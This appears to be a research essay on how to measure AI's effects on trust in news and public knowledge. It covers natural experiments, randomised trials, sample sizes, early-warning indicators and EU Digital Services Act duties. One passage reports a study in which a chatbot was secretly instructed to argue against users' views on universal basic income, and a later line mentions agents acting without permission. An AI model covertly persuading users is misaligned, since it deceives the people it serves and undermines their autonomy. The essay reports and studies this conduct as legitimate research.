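A single total is useful for choosing among many places, such as when a foundation decides which three of 20 countries to help first. It works best when its parts usually move together and a higher number on each is clearly worse. Neither condition holds for AI's effects. Disorientation can rise because people have become more realistic, and trust can fall because they have learned something. The mechanisms also produce different patterns across the measures, which a total hides.

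The Council of Europe's *Strengthening societal resilience to disinformation in Europe* proposes giving each policy area, such as education or the media, three ratings from 1 to 5, one each from existing statistics, a government questionnaire and a questionnaire for civil society groups. It deliberately gives no overall score. Suppose a ministry rates its media literacy programme at 5 and teachers' groups rate it at 1. An average of 3 would suggest a mediocre programme, but the separate ratings suggest one that has mostly not been put into practice, which calls for a different remedy.

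Using separate measures also raises the risk of false alarms. Someone who follows 20 independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm per year, has about a 64% chance of at least one in any given year. A campaigner could then publish only the measure that changed. Researchers can limit this by announcing beforehand which measures they will follow and how large a change they will count, and by publishing all of them every year.

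## Telling AI's effect from everything else

Even if pollsters correctly measure a fall in trust in news, they still don't know whether AI contributed to it. The Digital News Report put trust at 40% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, while weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%. But politics, social media feeds and the cost of living also changed over that year. In the United States, where people were presumably taking up chatbots too, Gallup found that trust in the media rose.

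The fall also seems too large for chatbot users alone to explain. They are a tenth of respondents, so if no one else's trust changed, theirs would have to drop by 30 points in a year to lower the average by three. Either most of the fall had another cause, or AI also lowered trust among people who don't use it for news.

Timing can also mislead. UCLA Anderson Review uses *Business Insider* to illustrate what AI has done to publishers, citing a 55% fall in its visits from search between April 2022 and April 2025. ChatGPT came out seven months into that period and AI Overviews 25 months in, and Google changed how it ranks websites several times in between. Some of the drop is probably due to AI, but we can't tell how much from this figure.

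To do better, researchers need people who didn't get AI, or got it later, and who otherwise resemble those who did.

### Places that got AI later

Television took two decades to reach all of Norway, so places that had it could be compared with places still waiting for it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in most countries on the same day. Spiro's test compared forecasts from before and after that launch, but without a place that got ChatGPT later, it is hard to separate AI's effect from that of other events that winter. The main exception is Google's AI Overviews, which became a default part of search in the United States in May 2024 and in the European Union only from early 2025.

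*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* used that gap to compare search visits to the same Wikipedia articles in different languages, with about half a million article pairs per comparison. After the American launch, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones. This amounts to about 100 million fewer visits a month.

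Like the television studies, this design assumes parallel trends, meaning that English and German visits would have kept changing in proportion if Google had launched nothing. Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers tested it in several ways. When they pretended that the launch had happened in March 2024, they found no effect. The result also holds if the languages drifted apart after the launch by up to about 40% of the largest drift before it. That margin is small, since a drift as large as one that had already occurred could make the effect indistinguishable from zero. The choice of comparison also affects the estimate. Against Japanese articles, over a shorter period, the fall was 16.5%.

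About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole 5% fall happened there, American visits from search fell by about 13%.

Researchers could try the same comparison on trust, with Germany as the control. The Digital News Report's survey runs early each year, so its 2024 and 2025 rounds fell on either side of the American launch. But the United States also elected Donald Trump between the two rounds, so researchers could not tell how much of any difference came from Google's launch.

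### When access disappears

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI cut off users there for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. It warns that the comparison could be biased because the kinds of people who use the programming site GitHub may differ between the countries.

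A larger problem is that the ban didn't remove access for everyone. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell sizeably but soon recovered, because Italian users got around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the ban and then faded over three days. Use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, also rose.

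Italy's ChatGPT ban is useful for studying outcomes that change within days, such as how much code people write. It is nearly useless for studying trust in news, because even a large effect on users would barely change the national average. Suppose 5% of Italians used ChatGPT regularly, half of them evaded the ban, and the other half's trust rose by 5 points within a month. Average trust across Italy would have risen by only 0.125 points.

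Outages can be used in the same way on a smaller scale. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in American shares fell while ChatGPT was down, which suggests that investors were using it to decide what to buy. Their method assumes that the timing of outages is unrelated to the outcome being studied. That assumption could fail in studies of news, since a chatbot may be most likely to crash when many people are asking it about the same event.

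### Assigning AI at random

Random assignment removes the need for a matching country. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid Americans to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension deleted AI Overviews from Google's results page and moved the other results up to fill the space. Overviews accounted for 42% of searches. On these, people clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search when they saw the overview and 0.61 when they didn't. On the other searches the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should if the overviews caused the difference. (In a later article for ProMarket, they put the fall in clicks at 39.8% instead of 38%.)

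The simpler method was roughly right in this case, since the Pew comparison of pages with and without overviews implied a 47% fall. But nobody could have known that until someone ran the experiment.

Random assignment fails if people leave one group more than another. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. Many of them dropped out, and others installed extensions to bypass it. Those who remained probably liked AI Mode, so Agarwal and Sen treat this group's results as exploratory.

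Chatbot trials with political outcomes mostly last a single sitting. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 British adults researched topics such as immigration with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount, and their trust in institutions, experts and the media also changed about equally. In Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning*, Americans learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google, and more than those with no outside help. In *The News with ChatGPT*, 921 participants in the United States and India reported learning more when they got their news through GPT-4o, but they were worse at telling true news from false.

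Longer trials exist, but they have measured other things or been small. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, and the trial measured whether they would turn to an AI or a person for support. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks and found that a chatbot corrected their views of the stories they discussed with it but didn't make them better at judging new stories on their own. Only 67 people completed that study.

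The largest long trial is by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, some users of the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

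The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while the eight weeks of hidden argument moved it by 0.034. The hidden argument had less effect partly because people seldom gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news to the home page to prompt more such conversations. People who had more of these conversations weren't persuaded any more than people who had fewer.

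Everyone in this trial had a chatbot, so it measured the effect of the hidden instruction, not of having a chatbot. To measure the effect of having one, researchers could offer free access to a random half of a sample. Suppose the offer raises regular use from 40% to 60%, and a few months later trust is 1 point lower in the half that got it. The offer changed the behaviour of only a fifth of that half, so the effect on those people is a drop of 1/0.2, or 5 points. Velez and colleagues made this adjustment and estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people the argument reached.

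The calculation assumes that the offer affects trust only by getting people to use the chatbot. But an email about AI might by itself make people wary of the news, as the quiz did with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. And because so many people already use chatbots, the half without an offer would include many users too.

### Recording when people start

Another approach is to follow the same people and note when each begins using a chatbot. Padilla and colleagues did this with browsing data and found that people searched less and visited smaller websites less after they started.

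Comparing AI users with non-users at a single moment is a poor way to measure AI's effect. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* reports a German survey in which people who used AI for news trusted the news more. This doesn't show that chatbots build trust in journalism, because people who already trusted the news may have been more likely to use AI for it.

A panel with adoption dates avoids this by comparing each person with their own earlier answers and with people who haven't started yet. It assumes that nothing else affecting trust changes around the time people start. That assumption fails if someone loses faith in their newspaper in March and turns to a chatbot in April as a result. Monthly interviews would show that trust fell first, but a yearly survey would not. The method also needs accurate dates, and people forget when they started. People have no start date to remember for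 AI Overviews, because Google switched them on.

### How many people it takes

Even a perfect comparison needs enough respondents. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means that if a change is real, the survey has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. For a yes-or-no question in two separate waves, the number needed in each wave is about

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the share who say yes and d is the change. With trust at 37% and 2,000 respondents a wave, the smallest change a pollster can reliably detect is about 4.3 points.

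If 10% of people use AI for news and this lowers their trust by 5 points, national trust falls by 0.5 points. Detecting a change that small takes about 146,000 respondents in each survey wave. The Digital News Report has almost 100,000 across all 48 of its markets.

| Share who use AI for news | National change if their trust falls 5 points | Respondents needed per wave |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 points | 146,000 |
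| 25% | 1.25 points | 23,000 |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 5,900 |

The effect is even harder to detect from one year to the next. If trust fell by 5 points among the 3% who started using chatbots for news between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, and did not change among anyone else, the national change would be 0.15 points. Detecting it would take about 1.6 million people in each wave. Comparing American and German trust would not have reliably detected such a small effect either, because the comparison involves four samples and so more random variation. The two countries' trends would have had to diverge by about 6 points to be detectable.

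In a national sample, nine out of ten interviews are with people who don't use AI for news, which is far more than the comparison needs and leaves too few users. A sample of 2,000 would include about 200 users, and the smallest detectable gap between them and everyone else would be 10 points. Interviewing 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users instead would lower that to 6 points on the same budget. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 1,500 of each. Finding 1,500 users means asking some 15,000 people a short screening question, but that costs far less than interviewing 146,000 people.

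The gap between the groups doesn't measure AI's effect, though, for the reason the German survey illustrates, so the pollster has to measure how the gap changes. Fresh samples can mislead here too. Suppose 7% of people use chatbots for news one year, and half of them trust the news. By the next year another 3% have started, and only 30% of these new users trust the news. Trust among users has dropped from 50% to 44%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

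Surveying the same people each year solves this and takes fewer interviews, because most differences between people persist from year to year. If people's answers in one year correlate at 0.7 with their answers the next, about 880 users and 880 non-users are enough to detect a 5-point effect. Drawing a fresh sample each year would require about 2,900 of each every year.

Trials also have trouble detecting small effects. On a yes-or-no question about basic income, Velez and colleagues could reliably have detected only a shift of nearly 4 points or more. Using a three-question scale and adjusting for people's earlier answers let them detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations.

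### People who don't use AI

Like the short Facebook trials, a comparison of users with non-users misses anything that AI does to both. If a share *a* of people use AI, using it changes their trust by *u*, and living in a country full of AI changes everyone's trust by *s*, then

national change = a × u + s,

while a comparison of the two groups measures only u. If a is 10%, u is −5 points and s is −2 points, national trust falls by 2.5 points, and four fifths of that fall appears nowhere in the comparison.

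AI could affect non-users in several ways. According to research cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), deepfakes are more likely to reduce trust in elections and the media generally than to hurt the candidate they depict. People who have only heard about deepfakes can lose trust too. Publishers may also cut back or close, which affects all their readers, including those who don't use AI. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports that the music site Stereogum blamed the overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and that the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Some people counted as non-users in surveys may also be using AI, since many of them read AI Overviews.

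Comparisons between countries include AI's effects on people who don't use it, because non-users count towards a country's average. But there are few countries to compare, and they differ in many ways besides AI use.

One design measures both u and s. In an experiment on help for unemployed graduates in France, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues varied the share of jobseekers who got help, from none in some areas to all in others. People who got help gained partly at the expense of those who didn't, which an ordinary trial would have counted as a pure gain. For AI, researchers could offer chatbots to nobody in some towns, a quarter of residents in others and three quarters in the rest. Comparing people who got no offer across the three kinds of town would show how their neighbours' use affected them. Like any trial that compares towns, this would miss effects that reached people through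 national newspapers or politicians.

### Whether the fears are overblown

Some researchers expect AI's effects to be small. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and that supply hardly matters. The internet is already full of falsehoods that almost nobody reads, and the few people who consume a lot of them seek them out. People also see so much more reliable news than misinformation that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance.

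Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, also point to the 2023 and 2024 elections, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. The AI catastrophe forecast for those elections did not occur. Simon and Altay attribute this to the difficulty of mass persuasion, and cite an American trial in which more than 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

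The case against a large persuasive effect from AI is strong and has grown stronger. The trial by Velez and colleagues was large enough to rule out an effect much above 0.07 standard deviations, on a subject they chose because opinions about it should be easy to change. They also cite Anthropic's figure that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, were about elections or voting.

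The arguments apply much less well to other harms. Someone who asks a chatbot what the council decided isn't looking for a falsehood, so low demand for misinformation doesn't protect them if the answer is wrong. The difficulty of changing votes also has no bearing on whether local news sites survive. Simon himself argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that careless use of AI by governments, parties and the news media could erode trust in them, and that this could do more damage than attempts to swing elections.

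Critics of the sceptics reply that the tests came too early or were too weak, and for trust a simple calculation supports them. In the British survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 9% of adults had used chatbots for political information before the July 2024 election, compared with 54% for television. If chatbots had changed trust by 5 points among that 9%, the average across all adults would have moved by less than half a point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* adds that attention has gone to deepfakes of national politicians, although AI might matter more in smaller races. Simon and Altay concede that research lags behind a new technology, and *Misinformation reloaded?* acknowledges that its evidence comes mostly from rich democracies.

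Weak tests can also make an absence of effect look better established than it is. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that a difference between chatbots and search of up to 0.05 on their scale would be negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13, and took this as support for no difference because the interval contains the whole negligible range. That conclusion would require the whole interval to fall inside the negligible range. Doing the research at all had an effect of 0.26, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective.

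If every null result can be dismissed because the study was too early, too small or too short, no evidence could count against the fear that AI is doing harm. To avoid this, both sides would have to say beforehand how large an effect they would care about. If they settled on a 2-point fall in trust among users, a trial would need about 9,100 people in each group, slightly fewer in total than the Facebook trial of 2020.

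## Which indicators could give early warning

A trial with 9,100 people in each group would take years to plan, run and publish, and a local newspaper that closed in the meantime would be unlikely to reopen. Acting sooner requires a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the harm it is meant to signal. Economists have long used indicators such as orders for new machinery, which tend to fall before factories lay people off.

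### Six tests for an indicator

A good early-warning indicator of epistemic harm from AI would pass six tests:

- It moves before the harm. The number of closed newspapers fails this test, because by then readers have already lost the reporting.
- It responds to AI more than to other causes. Confidence in government fails, because it also moves with scandals and elections.
- It has a baseline, meaning that someone measured it the same way before most people used AI.
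- Someone measures it often. A yearly survey can miss a change for almost a year, and pollsters may then need a second survey to rule out chance.
- It is hard to game. If regulators judged search companies by how many people clicked on sources, a company could cut its AI summaries off halfway through a sentence.
- It points to an action. A fall in edits to Wikipedia shows what needs support, but a fall in trust doesn't show whether anything needs fixing.

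The table scores nine candidate indicators as of December 2026, with 2 for passing a test, 1 for partly passing and 0 for failing. The scores are judgments, and someone else could reasonably change many of them by a point.

| Indicator | Moves early | Responds to AI | Baseline | Measured often | Hard to game | Points to an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dispersion | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
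| Trust calibration | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Response bias | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Click-through from search to sources | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| News avoidance | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Contributions to shared sources | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Error correlation in forecasts | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sameness of opinion | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Index totals | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

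Adding up the scores in each row would be a mistake, because a high score on one test can't make up for failing another. For example, an indicator that moves late gives no early warning, however often someone measures it.

Click-through is the best early-warning indicator because Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed that AI Overviews reduce it, and because browsers and search engines record every click. Its weakness is that outsiders have data only from panels of a few hundred or a few thousand people, while the search companies that hold the full records also design the pages.

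Contributions to shared sources have the best baseline, since Wikipedia and Stack Overflow keep public records of every edit and post. Activity on Stack Overflow dropped within months of ChatGPT's release. But volunteer sites also grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, so contribution counts mean little without comparison sites. AI-written answers could also hide a decline in human contributions.

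Trust calibration is more informative about harm than either of these, because it shows which unreliable outlets people have come to trust. But hardly anyone collects data on it, or on response bias. If response bias shifted toward blanket doubt, that would at least be a reason to replace general warnings about fakes with advice on which sources to check.

Error correlation can be linked directly to AI, because researchers can check whether the public's mistakes match those of the most popular models. But it is slow to measure. Spiro estimated that a reliable test needs about 500 questions, and nobody can score a forecast until the event has happened.

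Trust dispersion and news avoidance both have long baselines, but they respond to too many things besides AI. The trust gap between American parties shrank by 15 points in a year when AI use was growing, and most of the rise in news avoidance came before ChatGPT. Sameness of opinion is a worse indicator because people also agree when they have learned the same truth, and AI editing makes their writing more alike even if their opinions haven't changed. Index totals are the least useful because changes in their parts can cancel out and some of their data are years old.

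### What would have moved before television and 3G

Television and 3G offer a rough check on these scores because researchers now know their effects. The table shows how each indicator, or its nearest equivalent at the time, would have behaved.

| Indicator | Television | 3G |
|---|---|---|
| Trust dispersion | Too little data | A gap between rural and urban Europeans would have opened, but only once coverage had arrived |
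| Trust calibration | Too little data | Views of corruption followed actual corruption more closely, so no alarm |
| Response bias | No data | Approval fell in all but the least corrupt countries, just after coverage arrived |
| Click-through (nearest equivalent: use of older sources) | Radio ratings in New York fell by 60% to 80% within three years | No data |
| News avoidance | Probably little change, since people were choosing entertainment more than fleeing the news | No data |
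| Contributions (nearest equivalent: people standing for local office) | No data, though the number fell in the year after *The Cincinnati Post* closed | No data |
| Error correlation and sameness of opinion | No data | No data |
| Index totals (nearest equivalent: national averages) | Average political knowledge hardly changed while the gap between news followers and others grew | Moved with the harm, not before it |

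The use of older sources is the only indicator that would have given a long warning, because radio's collapse was obvious many years before an ordinary poll could have detected the fall in turnout. But it would also have raised a false alarm about private television in Canada, which didn't detectably change turnout.

The 3G results are less encouraging. Approval of governments fell only after coverage arrived, so a pollster asking about trust would have detected the effect once it had already begun. The only reliable early indicator was the coverage itself. For AI, the equivalent is how many people use it and for what.

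Both cases suggest measuring in two stages. Click-through rates and contribution counts can quickly show that people are changing where they find and share information. Slower measures, such as trust calibration and tests of local knowledge, can then show whether the change is harmful.

### Tying an indicator to AI

Usage data by region are the most useful addition. If AI is reducing click-through to local news, click-through should fall most in the regions where AI use grew most. In 2025, Ruth Appel and colleagues at Anthropic published figures on Claude use by country and American state, adjusted for population. The same year, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, reported that the share of ChatGPT messages seeking information had risen from 14% to 24% in a year.

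Each study covers one company's product, and the company decides when to publish. Monitoring would require monthly figures from all the large providers for the same regions. It would also have to compare changes over time, because regions that use AI heavily tend to be richer and better educated to begin with.

Dates of product changes are the second tool. If an indicator jumps in the week after a company updates its assistant, and similar jumps are rare in ordinary weeks, the update is a likely cause. This works only if outsiders know the dates. Google DeepMind's paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests a public log of significant model updates to help correct errors, and the log would be just as useful for measuring effects.

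Third, monitors can follow sentinel groups. Some countries track influenza through a small number of doctors' practices that report every case, without waiting for national statistics. For AI, the sentinels would be panels of heavy users, such as programmers, students or people who already get most of their news from chatbots.

A sentinel panel of heavy chatbot users could detect a five-point fall in trust among users now, perhaps ten years before a large national survey could. If weekly use of chatbots for news keeps growing by three points a year, it will reach 40% in ten years. A five-point fall among users would then lower national trust by two points, which a large survey might detect.

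Early users are unusual, however. Like those in the German survey, they may already be well informed, and so better protected than people who start later. A sentinel group of users also can't show how AI affects non-users. To measure those effects, monitors could track sentinel places, such as towns whose only news site depends heavily on search traffic.

Finally, monitors need to set their thresholds before they see the data. A complete rule names a measure, a size, a length of time and a response. For example, a regulator might commit to paying for a survey of what residents know about their council if visits from search to local news sites fall 15% further in the regions with the most AI use than in those with the least, for three months in a row. The three-month condition screens out brief fluctuations.

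A warning threshold can look more accurate than it is when it is tested on the same data used to choose it. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of ten honeybee colonies would collapse, raising an alarm when an indicator stayed above a threshold for at least five days. They chose the threshold that best separated those same ten colonies, so its accuracy on other colonies is unknown. They acknowledge this and call the exercise exploratory. Monitors of AI's epistemic harms should choose a threshold using data from earlier years or from particular regions, then leave that data out of the test.

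### How many alarms would be right

Even a good indicator can produce mostly false alarms if the harm is rare. Suppose a monitor checks 200 regions once a year for ten years, and harm is present in 100 of the 2,000 checks (5%). If the alarm goes off in 80% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones, it produces 80 correct alarms and 190 false ones.

1. Of the 100 harmful cases, the alarm goes off in 80.
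2. Of the 1,900 harmless cases, it goes off in 190.
3. The monitor gets 270 alarms, of which 80 are right, or about 30%.

A 10% false-alarm rate sounds low, but harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1.

A second indicator with the same error rates can help, depending on how the monitor combines the two. The table assumes that the indicators are independent within harmful cases and within harmless ones, so in each group the second is equally likely to go off whether or not the first does.

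| Rule | Harmful cases caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 1,900) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Act only if both go off | 64 | 19 | 77% |
| Act if either goes off | 96 | 361 | 21% |

Requiring both indicators to go off cuts false alarms by nine tenths but misses 36 harmful cases instead of 20. The benefit also depends heavily on the indicators being independent. If the second goes off in half of the cases where the first has given a false alarm, the monitor produces 95 false alarms and 64 correct ones, so only 40% of its alarms are correct. Two trust questions in the same survey would have this problem, since a change in who answers the survey would affect both. Wikipedia edits and a test of local knowledge are a much safer pair because they come from separate records.

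An alarm that is right 30% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the estimated probability of harm from 5% to 30%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1%. With 190 false alarms for every 80 correct ones, acting on a single alarm is worthwhile if the benefit of acting on a real harm is at least 2.4 times the loss from acting needlessly. Surveying a few thousand residents easily meets that condition, but withdrawing an AI product from a region probably doesn't. A regulator would want at least two independent alarms, followed by a direct test, before considering withdrawal.

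Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, argue that ecosystem managers should accept many false alarms if missing a collapse would do far more harm than a needless intervention. They recommend plotting how many harmful cases an indicator catches at each false-alarm rate, then choosing a point on the curve based on the harm each kind of error would do.

Nobody can draw that curve for epistemic harm yet, because it requires many past cases in which researchers know whether harm followed, and the history of television and newspapers supplies only a handful. The 5% rate of harm is also invented. If harm were present in 1% of cases, only about 7% of single alarms would be correct, and if it were present in 20%, two thirds would be.

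### Slowing down before a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a warning sign that would work without past cases. Some systems, such as a lake that can turn from clear to murky, have a tipping point beyond which they shift quickly to a different state and don't easily return. As such a system nears its tipping point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down.

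Suppose a scandal costs a town's newspaper 10 points of trust. In a resilient town, half of the remaining loss disappears every month, so after three months trust is only 1.25 points short. In a fragile town, a tenth of it disappears every month, and after three months trust is still 7.3 points short. A monitor doesn't have to wait for a scandal to see the difference, because small shocks arrive all the time. If φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after a month, and the monthly shocks have variance s², then:

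- the correlation between one month's trust and the next (the lag-1 autocorrelation) is φ, or 0.5 in the resilient town and 0.9 in the fragile one;
- the variance of trust around its average is s²/(1 − φ²), which is about four times as large in the fragile town.

A steady rise in both numbers is the usual warning sign. It appeals to people who worry about AI because they can use it without knowing the mechanism in advance.

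Researchers have already applied the idea to societies. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* used yearly records of building activity in the American Southwest and found slowing down before several upheavals. It suggests that trust in the old ways can collapse as distrust spreads from person to person, and that people's reluctance to disagree with the majority keeps a society stable until then. Chung, Chew and Lai (2016), in *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion*, studied support for American parties from 1980 to 2012 and found signs of slowing down before one irreversible shift in 1991. A single shift can't show how often slowing down occurs when nothing follows. The Pueblo study covers several upheavals, but both studies look back at cases whose outcomes the researchers already knew.

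Proverbio and colleagues set three requirements for using such signals. The system must have the right kind of tipping point, the available data must be able to reveal the slowing down, and the signal must separate systems that collapse from those that don't. In their mathematical models, bee colonies met the first requirement. In simulations, however, a year of data never produced a lasting signal. The signal became detectable only after about four years, far too long to be useful to a beekeeper.

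They then used temperature records from ten real hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five had a heavy mite infestation and collapsed, and five received treatment and survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. The researchers scored each indicator from 0 to 1, where 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the temperatures recorded every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. Average temperature scored best, at 0.66, so a drop in temperature was a more useful warning than signs of slowing down, although with only ten hives none of these scores is precise.

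Public knowledge may not meet even the first requirement, a suitable tipping point. The model of knowledge collapse by Acemoglu and colleagues has one only if people cut their effort sharply when its reward falls, which nobody has measured. Systems with no tipping point can also slow down, and Boettiger and colleagues list many systems that change suddenly without slowing down first. A large outside shock gives no warning of this kind. ChatGPT's release, which put a new source of answers in front of millions of people within weeks, looks more like such a shock than a slow drift towards a tipping point.

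Surveys would also fail the second requirement. Distinguishing a month-to-month correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 would take about 20 years of monthly polls at each level. Changes in polling method could produce a false signal. Suppose true trust in a source varies by about 2 points around an average of 40%, with a monthly correlation of 0.5. Polls of 1,000 people would show a correlation of about 0.31, because sampling error lowers the measured correlation. If the pollster switched to samples of 4,000, the figure would rise to about 0.43, and the town would seem to have become more fragile.

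It is also uncertain whether rising agreement or rising disagreement is the warning sign. *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (2026) simulated agents on a grid and found that opinion fragmented at an increasing rate before a new opinion took over. The fragmentation rose well before the new opinion's share did. If real publics behave the same way, a burst of disagreement might come before a period of unusual agreement, and a monitor who watched only for rising sameness would miss the early sign. Because this result comes from a simulation, it is a reason for caution about using sameness of opinion as an indicator, but hardly a basis for a new one.

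For now, slowing down is worth testing on data that arrive daily and go back many years, such as visits and edits to Wikipedia. It shouldn't guide decisions until researchers have shown that it distinguishes communities that decline from those that don't.

### Who is measuring

No organisation runs a monitoring system of the kind described here, though several hold parts of one or have proposed them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* contains the most specific proposals from a developer. It suggests three ways to measure AI's effect on what a society knows:

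- Simulation before release. Researchers would fill an imitation social network with AI agents that behave in different ways. They could then have some agents try to delete the evidence of a historical event, and watch whether others notice and restore it.
- Long-term studies that follow users.
- Analysis of real-world data, to see how the release of a new AI agent affects the health of stores of knowledge.

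Of the three, only simulation can give a result before the public has the product, but simulated users may not behave like real ones. If a network of agents caught every deletion, that would be little evidence that a country's archivists would do the same. Follow-up studies avoid this problem but are slow. The paper acknowledges that a loss of skills may take years to appear, that AI may have changed by the time a long study ends, and that measuring collective epistemic health is an open problem. It also argues that the public, not just developers, should help decide how much error is unacceptable before AI acts on its own in fields such as medicine.

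Developers' own studies of conversations are the best source on what people ask, but they don't cover what people do afterward. For example, they can show that more people are asking about the news, but not whether those people later vote, buy a newspaper or correct an encyclopedia. Linking conversations to surveys, with users' consent, would provide that information. Velez and colleagues did something like this by building their own chatbot.

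Government AI institutes have mostly tested models. Unusually for such a body, Britain's AI Security Institute has also measured what citizens know, in the comparison of chatbots and search engines that its researchers led (Luettgau and colleagues). The American government renamed its institute in 2025 and directed it towards security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls AI's harms to society diffuse and difficult to study, and lists understanding them as a research priority, but it doesn't collect data on them.

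Researchers have also proposed looking for signs of harm in social media posts. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts large numbers of posts about AI into categories, to show researchers where to look next. It has picked up problems such as agents acting without permission and grief over discontinued AI companions. It is less suited to epistemic harm across a population, because people complain about harms they notice, and they are unlikely to notice a decline in average judgment.

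### What European law requires

The strongest legal duties are in Europe. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the risks their services pose to society. They must also do so before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to media pluralism and "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as quoted from the act in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024).

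The duty to assess before launch could give monitors the baseline they usually lack, but the assessments have contained few measurements. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, examined the reports that Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in November 2025. It found that the companies listed many safeguards but disclosed no baselines, measurable outcomes or comparisons with what would have happened otherwise. The companies mostly blamed bad actors and said little about how their own designs affect public debate.

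Regulators have not yet asked for more. In its second yearly report, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, describes the companies' practices without calling any of them good. It says later editions will aim to identify best practices. This caution is understandable while the law is new, but companies still have no guidance on which indicators to report.

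On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, giving OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million Europeans who use its search function are only some of its users. It is unsettled whether the designation covers the rest of the chatbot, but they think the rest may qualify as a related system whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

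The act also lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request companies' internal data to study these risks, and others may use whatever is publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, made one of the first requests. It asked for data on the click-through indicator, meaning how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google's page and read the AI Overview. Regulators had received only 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most of them for data from social media (European Commission, 2026).

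From January, vetted researchers could ask OpenAI for monthly click-through from ChatGPT to news sites in each country, and the date of every change to how ChatGPT chooses sources. These data and the same figures from Google would cover the best-scoring indicator in the table. They would still miss questions that ChatGPT answers without searching the web, because those answers may offer no source to click on.
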